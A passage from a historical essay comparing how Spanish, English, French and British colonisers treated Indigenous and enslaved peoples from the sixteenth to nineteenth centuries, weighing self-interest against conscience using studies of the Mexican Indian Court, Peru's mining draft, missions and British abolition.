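The Jesuit Luis de Valdivia persuaded the king to try a purely defensive war from 1612, with missions in place of raids and no new slaves. In 1615 the prosecutor Fernando Machado toured estates near Concepción to free people soldiers had captured since then. The city council told him these people were servants, not slaves. When he tried to arrest some of its officials, they barricaded themselves in a commander's house, and he backed down. The Crown abandoned the defensive policy in 1626 and allowed slavery again. Valenzuela Márquez, in *Aucaes exiled to the city*, finds that most of the captives in seventeenth-century Santiago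 were women and young children, who generally became domestic servants. Few of them can have been the rebel warriors the decree was meant to punish.

The Mapuche gained more from Spain by fighting than any friar gained for them by argument. At Quillín in January 1641, the governor accepted the Biobío as a border and agreed to give up the fort at Angol. In return, Mapuche leaders promised to hand back captives, admit missionaries and help against Spain's European enemies. Spanish governors kept negotiating with them at large assemblies until the early nineteenth century, and Chile's army did not complete its conquest of their territory until the 1880s. Because the Mapuche could punish an attack, there was no power gap under the definition used here, and Spain's acceptance of the border is evidence of deterrence rather than restraint.

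The treaty did not stop the slave raids, because the officers who led them kept the profits while the colony as a whole bore the consequences. In 1655 the Mapuche rose again and overran Spanish estates well north of the border. López Lamerain notes that the uprising revived the case against slavery. The Jesuit Diego de Rosales took that case to Europe, and in 1674 the queen regent banned Mapuche slavery. The ban took another five years to come into effect in Chile, and colonists then kept many of the same people under other names. The court accepted Rosales's moral argument only after slavery had helped to bring on a disastrous war.

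### Suing in the king's courts

Most Indigenous people under Spanish rule lived in towns with their own land and officers. They were not slaves, but they paid tribute, and their Spanish neighbours wanted their fields and labour. Jurists classed them with widows and orphans as "miserable persons", whom the king had a special duty to help. The status gave them simpler procedures and free or cheap lawyers, on the assumption that they would never be able to look after themselves.

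The office of Protector of the Indians grew out of the same idea. Las Casas received the title in 1516, and bishops such as Zumárraga held it after him. A bishop could report abuses, but colonial judges disputed his power to punish anyone. Later in the century the Crown gave the work to salaried lawyers, who represented Indians in the high courts.

In 1592 the viceroy of Mexico opened a special tribunal, the General Indian Court. Any Indian or Indian town could bring a complaint there, including one against a Spanish landowner, a royal official, a priest or a chief. Indian taxpayers supported the court with a levy of half a real, a sixteenth of a peso, each year, while the colonists whose conduct made it necessary paid nothing. The levy covered the salaries of the court's staff, who were not supposed to charge their Indian clients. Borah took the title of *Justice by insurance* from this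 arrangement, in which each taxpayer paid a little in case they needed a lawyer one day.

Suing was still hard work. An early draft of *Justice as Checks and Balances* (Franco Vivanco 2018) describes a delegation from San Miguel Mesquitic that walked for two weeks to Mexico City in about 1640 to complain about a Spaniard on its land. The delegation arrived with the name of a lawyer and an earlier case to cite as precedent. The draft also describes two land disputes that ended differently. In 1680 men working for the Count of Santiago, a Spanish nobleman, attacked a village in Metepec at night and burned its houses. The viceroy ruled for the villagers and sent an official to restore their land. In 1691 the town of Tesayuca sued a farmer over a field called Tetitlan and produced a viceroy's order from 1552. The farmer answered that the order concerned a different field, Etetitlan. The town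 lost after four years and several appeals.

#### How often they won

The published version of this study, Franco-Vivanco's *Justice as Checks and Balances* (2021), replaces such examples with counts from archivists' summaries of about 14,000 claims made between 1592 and 1820. Franco-Vivanco used keywords to sort the claims by subject and flag those in which the Indians obtained protection. As a check, eleven students read a random sample of 3,000 summaries, with three students reading each one. The keywords found a favourable outcome in 13 per cent of claims and the students in about 25 per cent.

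These figures are lower than the claimants' true rate of success, because many summaries record a complaint without saying how it ended. The summaries are also short and ambiguous. The students' agreement on whether and how a case was resolved was about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study suggests that the court often helped Indians and often did not, but it does not show what share of decided cases they won. A favourable order also had an effect only if it reached the village and someone there obeyed it.

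Earlier notes by the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson cover 1,893 claims, mostly from the seventeenth century. Whole towns brought about half of them. Local officials were the defendants in 36 per cent, Spanish landowners and other local elites in 15 per cent, chiefs in 4 per cent and churchmen in 4 per cent, with the rest unclear. Indians therefore complained most about the king's own officers. The inspectors under the Laws of Burgos had been neighbours of the men they inspected, so the king could learn little from them about what was going on. The Indian Court relied instead on reports from the victims, who knew what had happened and had good reason to report it.

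Distance limited who could bring claims. Most came from central Mexico, and fewer came in the autumn, when people had to stay home for the maize harvest.

### Why the Crown protected anyone

Friars had been telling Spain's rulers for decades that they would answer to God for the deaths of the Indians, and there is no good reason to think Charles V disbelieved them. But protecting Indians also suited him. Slaves paid no tribute, and deaths from overwork left fewer people to pay it. A colonist who could pass thousands of Indian vassals on to his son was on his way to becoming a nobleman with a private army, months' travel from the king. Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt showed how real that danger was, and one of his captains urged him to make himself king of Peru.

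Yeager (1995) argues in *Encomienda or Slavery* that the Crown chose the encomienda over outright slavery, which would have paid better, partly to keep control of the colonies and partly because it had an ideological bias against slavery. The encomienda's rules reduced the Crown's income. They restricted how encomenderos could bequeath and trade their Indians, and stopped them moving workers to places where they would produce more. A holder who could not leave his workers to his children had reason to use them up, as colonists on Hispaniola had done.

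This is some support for conscience, but by Yeager's own reasoning, the restrictions that kept the Indians from being property also encouraged colonists to work them to death faster. Batchelder and Sanchez (2012), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, add that Spanish authorities knew at the time that encomiendas were helping to destroy the population, yet the Crown kept introducing the temporary kind, which was the most destructive. A ruler who cared mainly about Indian lives should have given up either the short tenure or the encomienda. The Crown seems to have cared more about the Indians' legal freedom and its own control over the colonists than about the Indians' survival.

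Philip II came close to giving up that control in the 1550s, when he was desperate for money. The encomenderos of Peru offered him several million pesos to make their grants permanent, and he was willing to sell, but the Council of the Indies objected. In 1560 Las Casas and another Dominican, acting for Peruvian chiefs, promised to beat the colonists' offer by 100,000 ducats if the king put the Indians under the Crown instead. The chiefs evidently thought an appeal to his conscience was more likely to succeed if they also offered money. Philip never completed either deal.

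The Indian Court's rulings offer a more systematic test of judges' motives. If judges were following their consciences, Indians should have done best in cases of cruelty. If they were protecting the king's interests, Indians should have done best where a ruling would weaken local landowners, and worst where it would cost the treasury money. *Justice as Checks and Balances* predicts the second pattern. Before 1700, after allowing for province and year, claims about land were 18 percentage points more likely to end favourably than other claims. Claims about mistreatment were about 6 points more likely to end favourably, and claims about taxes were about 10 points less likely.

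Over the court's whole history, land claims in the central provinces had an advantage of 25 points where the Indian population was falling and only about 6 where it was growing. Land claims also did better where encomenderos had been strong. Judges apparently gave more protection when workers were scarce and landowners were dangerous. Most of these differences shrank or disappeared after 1700, as the population recovered.

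The numbers have other possible explanations. Towns may have had better evidence about land, such as old titles and maps, than about beatings. Where many people had died, colonists may have seized more land, so more of the complaints were justified. The usual remedy in a land dispute was a written order of protection, which keywords might pick up more easily than other kinds of success. The low success rate for tax claims is harder to explain in these ways, though some of those claims may have been weak. On balance, the pattern favours interest as the main explanation, with a smaller role for conscience in mistreatment cases, where Indians did somewhat better than average.

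It is less clear whether the court saved lives. Franco-Vivanco compared provinces decade by decade and found that more favourable rulings were followed by slightly less population decline over the next decade, but the association was too weak to distinguish confidently from chance.

The Crown also limited its protection for its own benefit. At Potosí, the great silver mine in Peru, it organised forced labour itself.

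### The Ordinances of 1573

In July 1573 Philip II issued a general code for new expeditions, which Juan de Ovando, president of the Council of the Indies, had drafted. Levesque translates part of it in *The History of Micronesia*. Article 29 forbade anyone to call an expedition a conquest, in case the word gave people an excuse for using force. The approved term was "pacification". Discoverers could not make war on Indians, help one group against another or take anything by force. They could take three or four Indians with them as paid interpreters, but taking any others away was punishable by death. If friars were willing to explore a country, they had to go first.

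This was a real change from the Requirement, which had treated a refusal to submit as grounds for war. But Indians still could not refuse to have Spaniards living among them. According to another translation, HUD User's *The Laws of the Indies*, new towns had to stand on vacant land where they would do no harm, or have the Indians' free consent. Under Article 136, if Indians objected to a town, the settlers were to explain several times that they wanted only friendship and the Indians' salvation. If the Indians still refused, the settlers were to build anyway, leave private property alone, and do no more harm than they needed to defend themselves and keep the work going. This closely resembles the case of the fort, which Vitoria's right to travel allowed.

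Some methods of peaceful conversion were dishonest too. Missionaries could invite chiefs' sons to the Spanish town on the pretext of teaching them, then hold them hostage. If people refused to hear the gospel, friendly Indians could lure them to a meeting where preachers were hiding.

Article 25 of the 1573 Ordinances ended royal funding for expeditions unless the king gave special permission, because earlier explorers had wasted his money. Leaders had to pay for their own expeditions. They could recover their costs from land, mines or captives, but the Ordinances forbade them to take captives. Many petitioned for war as a last resort, and the Crown or its courts often agreed. In 1574, Toledo and the high court at La Plata approved the enslavement of the Chiriguano. That same year, the viceroy of Mexico allowed soldiers to keep captured Chichimecas for thirteen years.

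The Chichimeca war nevertheless ended roughly as the Ordinances intended. It had begun around 1550, after the discovery of silver at Zacatecas, and had cost a great deal without making the roads safe. In 1585 the Council of the Indies refused a request for all-out war. The next viceroys concluded that soldiers were provoking attacks so that they could take slaves. They withdrew many of the soldiers, released captives, and gave the Chichimecas food, clothing and tools. By the early 1590s most of the fighting had stopped, and the gifts cost less than the army had. This was good policy and surely saved lives, but the Crown sacrificed little by it, since it turned to it only after decades of failing to win by force.

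### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* Yes. The New Laws called the Indians free vassals of Castile. Petitioners who wanted slaves rarely denied this. They argued that a particular people had forfeited its freedom by rebelling, eating human flesh or abandoning the faith.

2. *What rule protected them?* The general ban on slavery, the limits on the encomienda, the right to sue with a lawyer's help, and from 1573 the ban on unlicensed wars of conquest. The Mapuche had a treaty.

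3. *What did obeying cost?* Ending the encomienda would have cost the leading colonists most of their wealth, and they fought a war to keep it. Freeing slaves cost their owners a smaller but still substantial sum. For the Crown, both measures increased the number of people who paid it tribute. Tax relief would have reduced its income, and the Indian Court granted it less readily.

4. *Who enforced it?* Royal judges and a few determined officials, such as Cerrato and Núñez Vela. The most useful addition was the Indians' own complaints, which reached the viceroy without passing through the local officials they accused. The Mapuche enforced their border with an army.

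5. *What happened?* The Crown gave up its most expensive reform within three years and kept the ban on slavery with a growing list of exceptions. Some slaves went free, and some towns kept land that they would otherwise have lost. In central Mexico the Indigenous population reached its lowest point in the first half of the seventeenth century and then began to grow.

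## Labour, land, trade and missions compared, 1570 to 1800

From 1570 Europeans in the Americas wanted increasingly different things. Spain drafted miners in Peru, English colonists took farmland in Virginia and New England, French traders bought furs around the Great Lakes, and Spanish missionaries gathered converts in Paraguay and California. All of them accepted that the people they dealt with were human, so this cannot explain why the results differed so much. Before 1700, Mexico's Indian Court gave villages more help where workers were scarce, which suggests that conquered people fared better when their rulers had a use for them.

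### What a village is worth

Suppose a company has conquered a village and can use it in one of three ways. Trading with the villagers earns it 400 coins a year. Forcing them to work earns 900, but guards cost 400, which leaves 500. Driving them out and renting their fields to settlers earns 500 a year, but requires a war that costs 4,000 coins. The company borrows this at 5 per cent, so it pays 200 a year in interest and keeps 300.

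| Yearly profit | Trade | Forced labour | Clearing the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| Guards cost 700, because escape is easy | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| A new crop raises rents to 900 | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| An epidemic kills half the village | 200 | 250 | 400 |

At first the company profits most by keeping the villagers alive as forced labour. If they can easily escape, it profits most by leaving them free and trading with them. Clearing the land becomes more profitable than trade once rents pass 600, and more profitable than forced labour once they pass 700.

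The epidemic, the least obvious case, halves the profits from labour and trade because they depend on the number of people. It also halves the cost of guards. The fields are as large as before, but the war now costs only 2,000 coins. The survivors are therefore in more danger, although nobody's opinion of them has changed. Scarcity may make each remaining worker more valuable, which would offset some of this danger.

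The villagers can protect themselves by making the war more expensive. If the war costs 12,000 coins, the interest is 600 a year, but clearing the land yields only 300 even at the higher rent.

Restraint here would mean, for example, going on trading after rents had risen, at a cost of 300 coins a year.

### The draft for the silver mines

By the early 1570s epidemics had made workers scarce and expensive at the silver mines of Potosí, more than 4,000 metres above sea level in what is now Bolivia. In 1573 Viceroy Toledo set up a labour draft, the *mita*, named after an older Inca system. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, by the economist Melissa Dell (2010), describes its terms. More than 200 Indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men each year, about 14,000 to Potosí and 3,300 to Huancavelica, which supplied mercury for refining the silver. Each man was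 supposed to serve one year in seven. Some travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, and the pay was well below what they needed to live on, so their villages had to help support them. Village leaders who could not supply enough men had to pay for substitutes in silver.

Toledo surveyed the mines to work out the smallest number of men that would restore production. The limit of a seventh was already the rule for local drafts in Peru, and Spanish officials did not want to destroy the population as Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. The Crown expected to need miners for generations, so it had good reason to limit the draft.

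The mine owners had no such reason, because they received new men every year. The men carried heavy loads of ore up ladders from shafts hundreds of feet deep, then came out hot and damp into freezing air. The geographer Linda Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reports several hundred deaths a year from accidents alone, besides lung disease and mercury poisoning. But she thinks the draft reduced the population mainly by driving people to leave their villages and breaking up families. Work in Ecuador's textile workshops was harsher than in many other forced jobs, but the workshops stood in Indian villages, where workers could live with their families and farm, and those communities survived better.

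People could escape the draft by leaving their home communities, because it applied only to those living there. Abad and Maurer (2021), in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*, explain that a shortage of workers can strengthen forced labour by raising wages, so that employers save more by using force, or weaken it by giving workers other places to go. By the end of the eighteenth century the draft supplied only about 3,000 men a year to Potosí. Spain abolished it in 1812.

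#### Whether the draft still does harm

To test whether the draft did lasting damage, Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of the drafted region's boundary. Much of that boundary follows the edge of the Andes, where the two sides would differ even without the draft. She therefore used a stretch in southern Peru where altitude, language and the tax rates of 1572 were about the same on both sides. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably due to the draft.

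Dell estimated that households on the drafted side consumed about 25 per cent less in 2001. Stunted growth among schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common there, against a regional average of 40 per cent. The stunting result is firmer because it draws on about four times as many districts.

She argues that the Crown kept large estates out of the drafted districts because their owners would have competed with it for workers. Villages there held on to their communal land. But soon after the draft ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants secure titles. In districts with large estates, the owners could lobby for roads, which small farmers still use. If she is right, the Crown protected village land largely because it wanted the villagers' labour.

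Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, dispute both Dell's boundary and her explanation. In records of 500 Indigenous settlements, they found communities drafted for forced labour mixed together with exempt ones, with no clear line between them. The drafted communities lost more people in the first century but recovered before independence, and they found no difference between the two groups today in literacy, roads or night-time light. Abad and Maurer add that none of the historians Dell cites says the Crown restricted estates to protect the draft.

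If Dell put some communities on the wrong side of the line at random, the errors would normally hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so their objection alone does not explain her result. The early harm is less disputed. Dell reports that in 1689 the ratio of men to women was 22 per cent lower in drafted districts. In *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, Carpio and Guerrero (2021) use present-day surnames to argue that the draft removed much of the native-born male population through death and flight, though they too compare areas across a boundary.

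### Settlers who wanted the land

The historian Patrick Wolfe argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that colonies of settlement follow a "logic of elimination", in which settlers want to replace the people on the land by killing them, expelling them or absorbing them until they no longer exist as a separate people. He therefore distinguishes elimination from genocide, though one can become the other. In the Pinky Show interview *What is settler colonialism?*, he contrasts this with slavery, where owners try hard to keep valuable workers alive. This is too generous to slave owners, since Spaniards on Hispaniola and later sugar planters in the Caribbean worked people to death when they could easily replace them.

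Virginia fits Wolfe's account fairly well. About a hundred English colonists landed at Jamestown in 1607 among some 15,000 people under the paramount chief Powhatan. The colonists could not feed themselves without maize, which they bought or took from Powhatan's people. Their charter called for converting the Indians, and in 1614 John Rolfe married Powhatan's daughter Pocahontas, who had been baptised. Rolfe had begun growing tobacco for export. Tobacco exhausts the soil within a few years, so planters kept needing new fields, and Powhatan's people had already cleared the best ones.

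In March 1622 Powhatan's successors attacked the Virginia settlements and killed 347 colonists, at least a quarter of the total. Edward Waterhouse, an official of the Virginia Company, wrote that the colonists were now free to destroy their attackers and enjoy "their cultivated places". He also proposed forcing Indians to do menial work, so he wanted their labour as well as their land. The colonists burned Indian villages and crops for years. A treaty of 1646 reserved the country north of the York River for the Indians, but the colony opened it to settlers three years later. By about 1670 Virginia had some 40,000 colonists, and officials counted only 725 Indian bowmen.

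An epidemic killed most of the people along the New England coast between 1616 and 1619, and the Pilgrims built Plymouth in 1620 on the site of an empty village. The seal of the Massachusetts Bay Company showed an Indian asking the English to "come over and help us". The company's governor, John Winthrop, argued that the Indians had only a limited right to their land because they had not fenced it or kept cattle, so the English could take the rest if they left them enough. Winthrop could accept that the Indians had reason, which Vitoria had treated as the basis of ownership, and still justify taking most of their land.

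Conversion gave little protection either. By 1674 about 1,100 Indians lived in Christian "praying towns" in Massachusetts. When war broke out with other Indians in 1675, the colony confined hundreds of these Christians on Deer Island in Boston Harbor, where many died of cold and hunger that winter. The colonists sold war captives into slavery abroad, which brought in money and removed people from the land.

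*Reflections on the Anthropology of Sovereignty and Settler Colonialism* notes that settlers elsewhere also used Indigenous people as workers while taking their land. *A Structure, Not an Event* accepts much of Wolfe's theory but argues that Indigenous peoples "exist, resist, and persist". Wolfe describes what settlers tend to want, but they did not always get it. The Pamunkey and Mattaponi, who belonged to Powhatan's chiefdom, still hold reservations in Virginia.

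### Traders who needed partners

The French around the Great Lakes wanted beaver pelts but had far too few people to hunt the animals themselves, and they needed Indigenous allies against the English and the Iroquois. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how the French and the mostly Algonquian-speaking peoples of the region dealt with each other when neither could give the other orders. Each side had to persuade the other, often by appealing to a half-understood version of the other's customs.

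Murders between the French and the Algonquians were hard to settle because French law demanded the killer's death, while the Algonquians expected his relatives to make amends with gifts or captives. In 1683 a group of Indians killed two French traders near Lake Superior. The French commander Daniel Duluth caught several suspects and had two of them shot, one for each dead Frenchman. He let the others go and gave presents to the relatives of the men he had executed. Neither French nor Algonquian custom would have led to this outcome, but both sides could accept it.

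The French were much less careful with a people who obstructed them. The Meskwaki, whom they called the Fox, fought France's allies and interfered with trade further west. French governors tried to destroy them, and in 1730 a French and Indigenous army killed several hundred as they fled across the Illinois prairie. Trade protected Indigenous partners, sometimes at their neighbours' expense. Further south, English traders in Carolina bought captives whom their partners had seized from other nations. Alan Gallay's *The Indian Slave Trade* (2002) estimates that the English enslaved 24,000 to 51,000 people in this way between 1670 and 1715.

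After Britain conquered New France in 1760, General Jeffery Amherst decided he no longer needed to court the Indians. He cut the customary presents and limited sales of gunpowder. In 1763 an alliance associated with the Odawa leader Pontiac captured most of the British forts in the region. During the war, British officers at Fort Pitt gave visiting Delaware leaders blankets from a smallpox hospital, and Amherst proposed the same tactic in a letter. The British soon resumed the presents, and a royal proclamation barred settlers from land west of the Appalachians.

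White ends his account in 1815, when Britain abandoned its allies there and the United States no longer had to compete with a European power for their support. American settlers wanted farms, and the government pushed most of the region's peoples off their land over the next few decades.

For most of this period there was no power gap around the Great Lakes, so French politeness is weak evidence of restraint. Trade and the Indians' military strength also declined at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each protected them. Amherst's behaviour suggests that strength mattered a great deal. The British still wanted furs in 1761, but he treated the hunters worse as soon as he thought they had nobody else to turn to.

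### Missionaries who wanted converts

A missionary wanted people to accept baptism and then live as Christians under supervision, which meant keeping them in one place. He had no reason to work them to death. But he believed that someone who died baptised could go to heaven, so he did not see a mission with a high death rate as a complete failure.

The Jesuits began founding missions among the Guaraní of Paraguay in 1609. Many Guaraní came willingly, to escape slave raiders from São Paulo and forced labour for Spanish colonists. The raiders then attacked the missions and carried off tens of thousands of people. The Jesuits obtained firearms for the Guaraní, who defeated the raiders at Mbororé in 1641. The Guaraní were already farmers, and Newson reports in *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* that their missions produced enough cotton, hides and *yerba mate*, a kind of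 tea, to export.

In *The Missions of Paraguay* (2004), Livi Bacci and Ernesto Maeder reconstructed the missions' population from their records. It grew from perhaps 40,000 in the 1640s to about 141,000 in 1732. The missions recovered from repeated epidemics because nearly everyone married young and had children. In the 1730s disease, famine and military service cut the population almost in half, but it then began to grow again.

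The Crown did not always protect the Guaraní, even though they had been loyal subjects for more than a century and had fought for Spain several times. In 1750 Spain agreed to give Portugal the land of seven missions and ordered about 30,000 Guaraní to leave. Many refused, and in 1756 a joint Spanish and Portuguese army killed about 1,500 of them in a single battle and lost hardly any of its own men.

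Spanish Franciscans ran the missions of California from 1769 until the 1830s. Most of the native people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. They could refuse baptism, at least in principle, but once baptised they could not leave without permission, and soldiers brought back those who ran away. The friars locked unmarried girls and women in dormitories at night to protect their chastity. The dormitories were crowded and often filthy. Soldiers and settlers had also brought syphilis to the coast.

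Historians working from the mission registers generally find 70 or 80 deaths and about 40 births a year for every 1,000 people. At those rates, a mission without new converts would lose half its people in about twenty years. In 1820 Mariano Payeras, who headed the missions, told his superiors that people who had been healthy in the wild weakened and died once they took up mission life, but the friars continued to recruit.

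Few of these deaths were violent. Newson cites an estimate that raids and military campaigns caused about 6 per cent of the population decline in central and northern California between 1770 and 1848, a period that extends past the end of the missions. She doubts that mission work was hard enough to kill many people. The friars probably wanted their converts to live, but to keep them alive they would have had to let them leave, which the friars believed would endanger the converts' souls.

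The two sets of missionaries shared a religion and similar aims, so their intentions do not explain the difference in population. The Guaraní kept more of their old way of life, including farming, and many of their own leaders. They also had a stronger reason to stay, and the Jesuits kept most other Europeans out.

### Newson's regional comparisons

Newson's comparisons across Spanish America support only part of the simplest economic prediction, that conquerors will preserve people whose work they need. By one estimate, the coast of the central Andes had 58 people at the conquest for every one left in 1571, while the highlands had 3.4. In central Mexico, the ratio between 1532 and 1608 was about 26 to one on the coast and 13 to one on the plateau. The exact figures depend on disputed starting populations, but the contrast between highlands and coast holds up.

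Newson finds that tropical disease is not enough to explain the early losses. The first clearly documented yellow fever epidemic in the Americas came only in the 1640s, and malaria probably spread too slowly to account for them. Smallpox does well in cool, dry climates, and it should have spread more easily through the crowded highlands than among scattered lowland villages. She allows that other tropical diseases may turn out to have mattered.

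Newson gives more weight to the kind of society the Spaniards found. Highland peoples already paid tribute and owed labour to their own rulers, so the Spaniards could take over the existing system and leave much of village life in place. Small farming groups and hunter-gatherers had no such system. The Spaniards sent missionaries to many of them and enslaved others. She thinks people in missions were probably treated better than those in encomiendas or labour drafts, but they suffered greater losses because mission life required them to change almost everything.

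Population size also affected survival. By one estimate, measles needs a population of 200,000 to 300,000 to keep circulating. Most people in a population that large catch it as children, but in a small community it dies out, then returns years later and kills adults as well, leaving fewer parents and fewer possible marriage partners. Newson describes two Tupi-speaking peoples of Brazil whose fates differed for such reasons. The Tapirapé kept marriage rules that had limited their numbers, and they declined, while the Tenetehara had more flexible rules and survived.

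The economic account fits the evidence better once it includes how easily employers could replace their workers. Slave owners on the frontiers of Chile and northern Mexico treated captives less harshly than owners in the early Caribbean had, which Newson attributes to the shortage of labour. She also suggests, more tentatively, that severe population losses in sixteenth-century Mexico forced employers to attract workers with better pay and conditions, which helped the population begin recovering in the 1620s. Highland Peru lost a smaller share of its people at first, so the labour draft survived, and recovery came more than a century later.

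But a region's wealth often left its people worse off. Sugar estates took both land and labour, and nearby mines drew men away from their villages. Few Spaniards settled in Oaxaca in the sixteenth century, and its villages kept much of their land and later defended it in court. Being useful to the Spaniards gave people some protection against deliberate killing but exposed them to overwork, infection and the loss of their fields.

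### What interest leaves unexplained

Some settlers did pay to treat people better. William Penn received Pennsylvania from the king of England in 1681 and wrote to the Lenape, who lived there, that he wanted to settle with their consent. He bought land from them, and his Quaker colony had no militia to take it by force. Buying land was cheaper than fighting for it, so self-interest partly explains the purchases. But Virginians had faced much the same choice, and Penn's religion is the most plausible reason he chose differently. His sons, who were short of money, produced a doubtful old deed granting as much land as a man could walk in a day and a half. In 1737 they sent trained runners along a prepared path and claimed about 1,200 square miles.

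Profit is also a poor explanation for some of the cruelty. In 1637 soldiers from Connecticut and Massachusetts, with Indigenous allies, set fire to a Pequot fort at Mystic and killed at least 400 people, many of them women and children. The colonists enslaved other Pequots after the war, so they knew that captives were worth money. Fear and revenge are better explanations, and revenge fits Manne's argument that people resent only those they see as having minds.

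### The five questions

1. *Were they recognised as human?* Yes, in all four arrangements. The English and the missionaries wanted converts, the French made alliances and often married into Indigenous families, and Spain counted its drafted miners as free vassals.

2. *What rule protected them?* In Peru, the limit of one man in seven and a legal wage. In Virginia, treaties. Around the Great Lakes, the customs of the alliance. The Guaraní had royal exemptions from private forced labour, and in California the friars had a religious duty of care that also kept people confined.

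3. *What did obeying cost?* Limiting the draft cost the Crown some silver at once but preserved its supply of miners. Virginia's planters would have had to give up their best new land. French officers paid for peace in presents, which were cheaper than war. In California, letting people leave would have meant giving up the purpose of the missions.

4. *Who enforced it?* Royal officials in Peru, who also had to keep the mines supplied. The English settlers largely judged their own conduct. The Great Lakes peoples and the Guaraní had weapons, though the Guaraní could not hold out against two European armies.

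5. *What happened?* Peru's highland communities survived, with heavy losses. Coastal peoples in Virginia and New England lost nearly all their land. Those around the Great Lakes kept most of theirs until Europeans stopped competing for their help. The Guaraní missions lost about half their people in the decades after Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767. In California the missions' closure in the 1830s brought little relief, since most of the land went to ranchers.

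## British antislavery and the settler frontiers, 1787 to 1873

A century after William Penn paid for land, other Quakers began a campaign against the slave trade that asked much more of their country. In 1783 English Quakers published a pamphlet warning that the trade would not go unpunished, and in 1787 Quakers made up most of a new London committee to abolish it. Britain was then the leading slave-trading nation. Over the next eighty years it left the trade, freed the slaves in its colonies and sent warships to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

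During the same decades, British colonists took Tasmania from its people, few of whom survived, and Americans killed thousands of Native people in California. Some leading British abolitionists also tried to protect Indigenous peoples in the colonies, but with far less success.

### The campaign against slavery

By the mid-eighteenth century, according to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons already thought slavery immoral because it violated every man's right to liberty. Yet hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* treats this gap between belief and action as central, noting that many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified and still did nothing. Recognising Africans as human was evidently not enough to start a campaign, though it is hard to imagine a campaign without that recognition.

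Dissenters formed the core of the movement. They were Protestants, such as Quakers, Methodists and Baptists, who stood outside the established Church of England or were leaving it. They believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and many Britons took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. The Dissenters also saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that oppressed them at home. The Church of England, which still claimed tithes from them, owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the Dissenters made large sacrifices mainly to save England, and less from a sense of duty to Africans. The slaves still benefited, but this kind of motive protects only victims whose suffering believers regard as a national sin.

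In 1791 and 1792 campaigners sent Parliament petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of Britain's adult men. Some people had already petitioned against their own interests, including 769 Sheffield cutlers who asked for abolition in 1789 even though they expected to lose sales to Africa. War with revolutionary France then made conservatives afraid of any reform, and Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807. By then a new government supported the ban, and many conservatives found it an easier concession to public opinion than giving more people the vote.

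Emancipation took another 26 years. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, enough to decide which party governed. Slaves also put pressure on Parliament by rebelling in Jamaica in 1831. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of them and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. The threat was serious because slaves in Haiti had already defeated a French army, and it gave Parliament a reason other than conscience to act.

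The act of 1833 gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, which the government expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years. The roughly 800,000 slaves received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until another campaign ended that system in 1838. Most abolitionists opposed the compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person. But it probably made emancipation easier to carry out. When Charles V tried to end the encomienda in 1542 without paying its holders, those in Peru went to war, though they were also stronger than the British planters.

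### How much Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimated eight kinds of loss to Britain, each as a share of national income, and averaged them over the years 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
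| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |

They give the total as 1.78 per cent a year, but the eight figures add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so they may have left that figure out of the sum. They also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease among sailors off West Africa.

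Most of this was business that Britain would have done if it had kept trading slaves and supplying its colonies with them, and very little was government spending on suppression. Forgone gains belong in the estimate because they count as restraint, but they depend on a guess about sixty years of trade that never happened. If the figures measure lost sales rather than lost profits, they overstate the damage, because merchants could put their ships and money to other uses. Much of the compensation went to owners living in Britain, so it was more a transfer within the country than a loss to it. Even half the estimate would be a large sacrifice. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, gave 1 per cent of its income.

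The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up much less through abolition than it seemed to. He held that the sugar colonies had been in decline since American independence and that an industrialising Britain no longer needed them, so abolition suited British capitalism. In the invented example of the hill village, leaving the people in peace similarly suited the ruler before anyone found silver.

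Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament attacked it. According to figures that Kaufmann and Pape draw partly from his work, British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The British West Indies' share of the country's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in the years around abolition. Over the next 35 years their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while that of competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape describe Williams's thesis of decline as discredited, and the figures support them for 1807. Williams is more persuasive about 1833, when the planters had less to lose and few allies in Parliament, though the ban of 1807 had helped to weaken them.

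#### Stopping other countries' slavers

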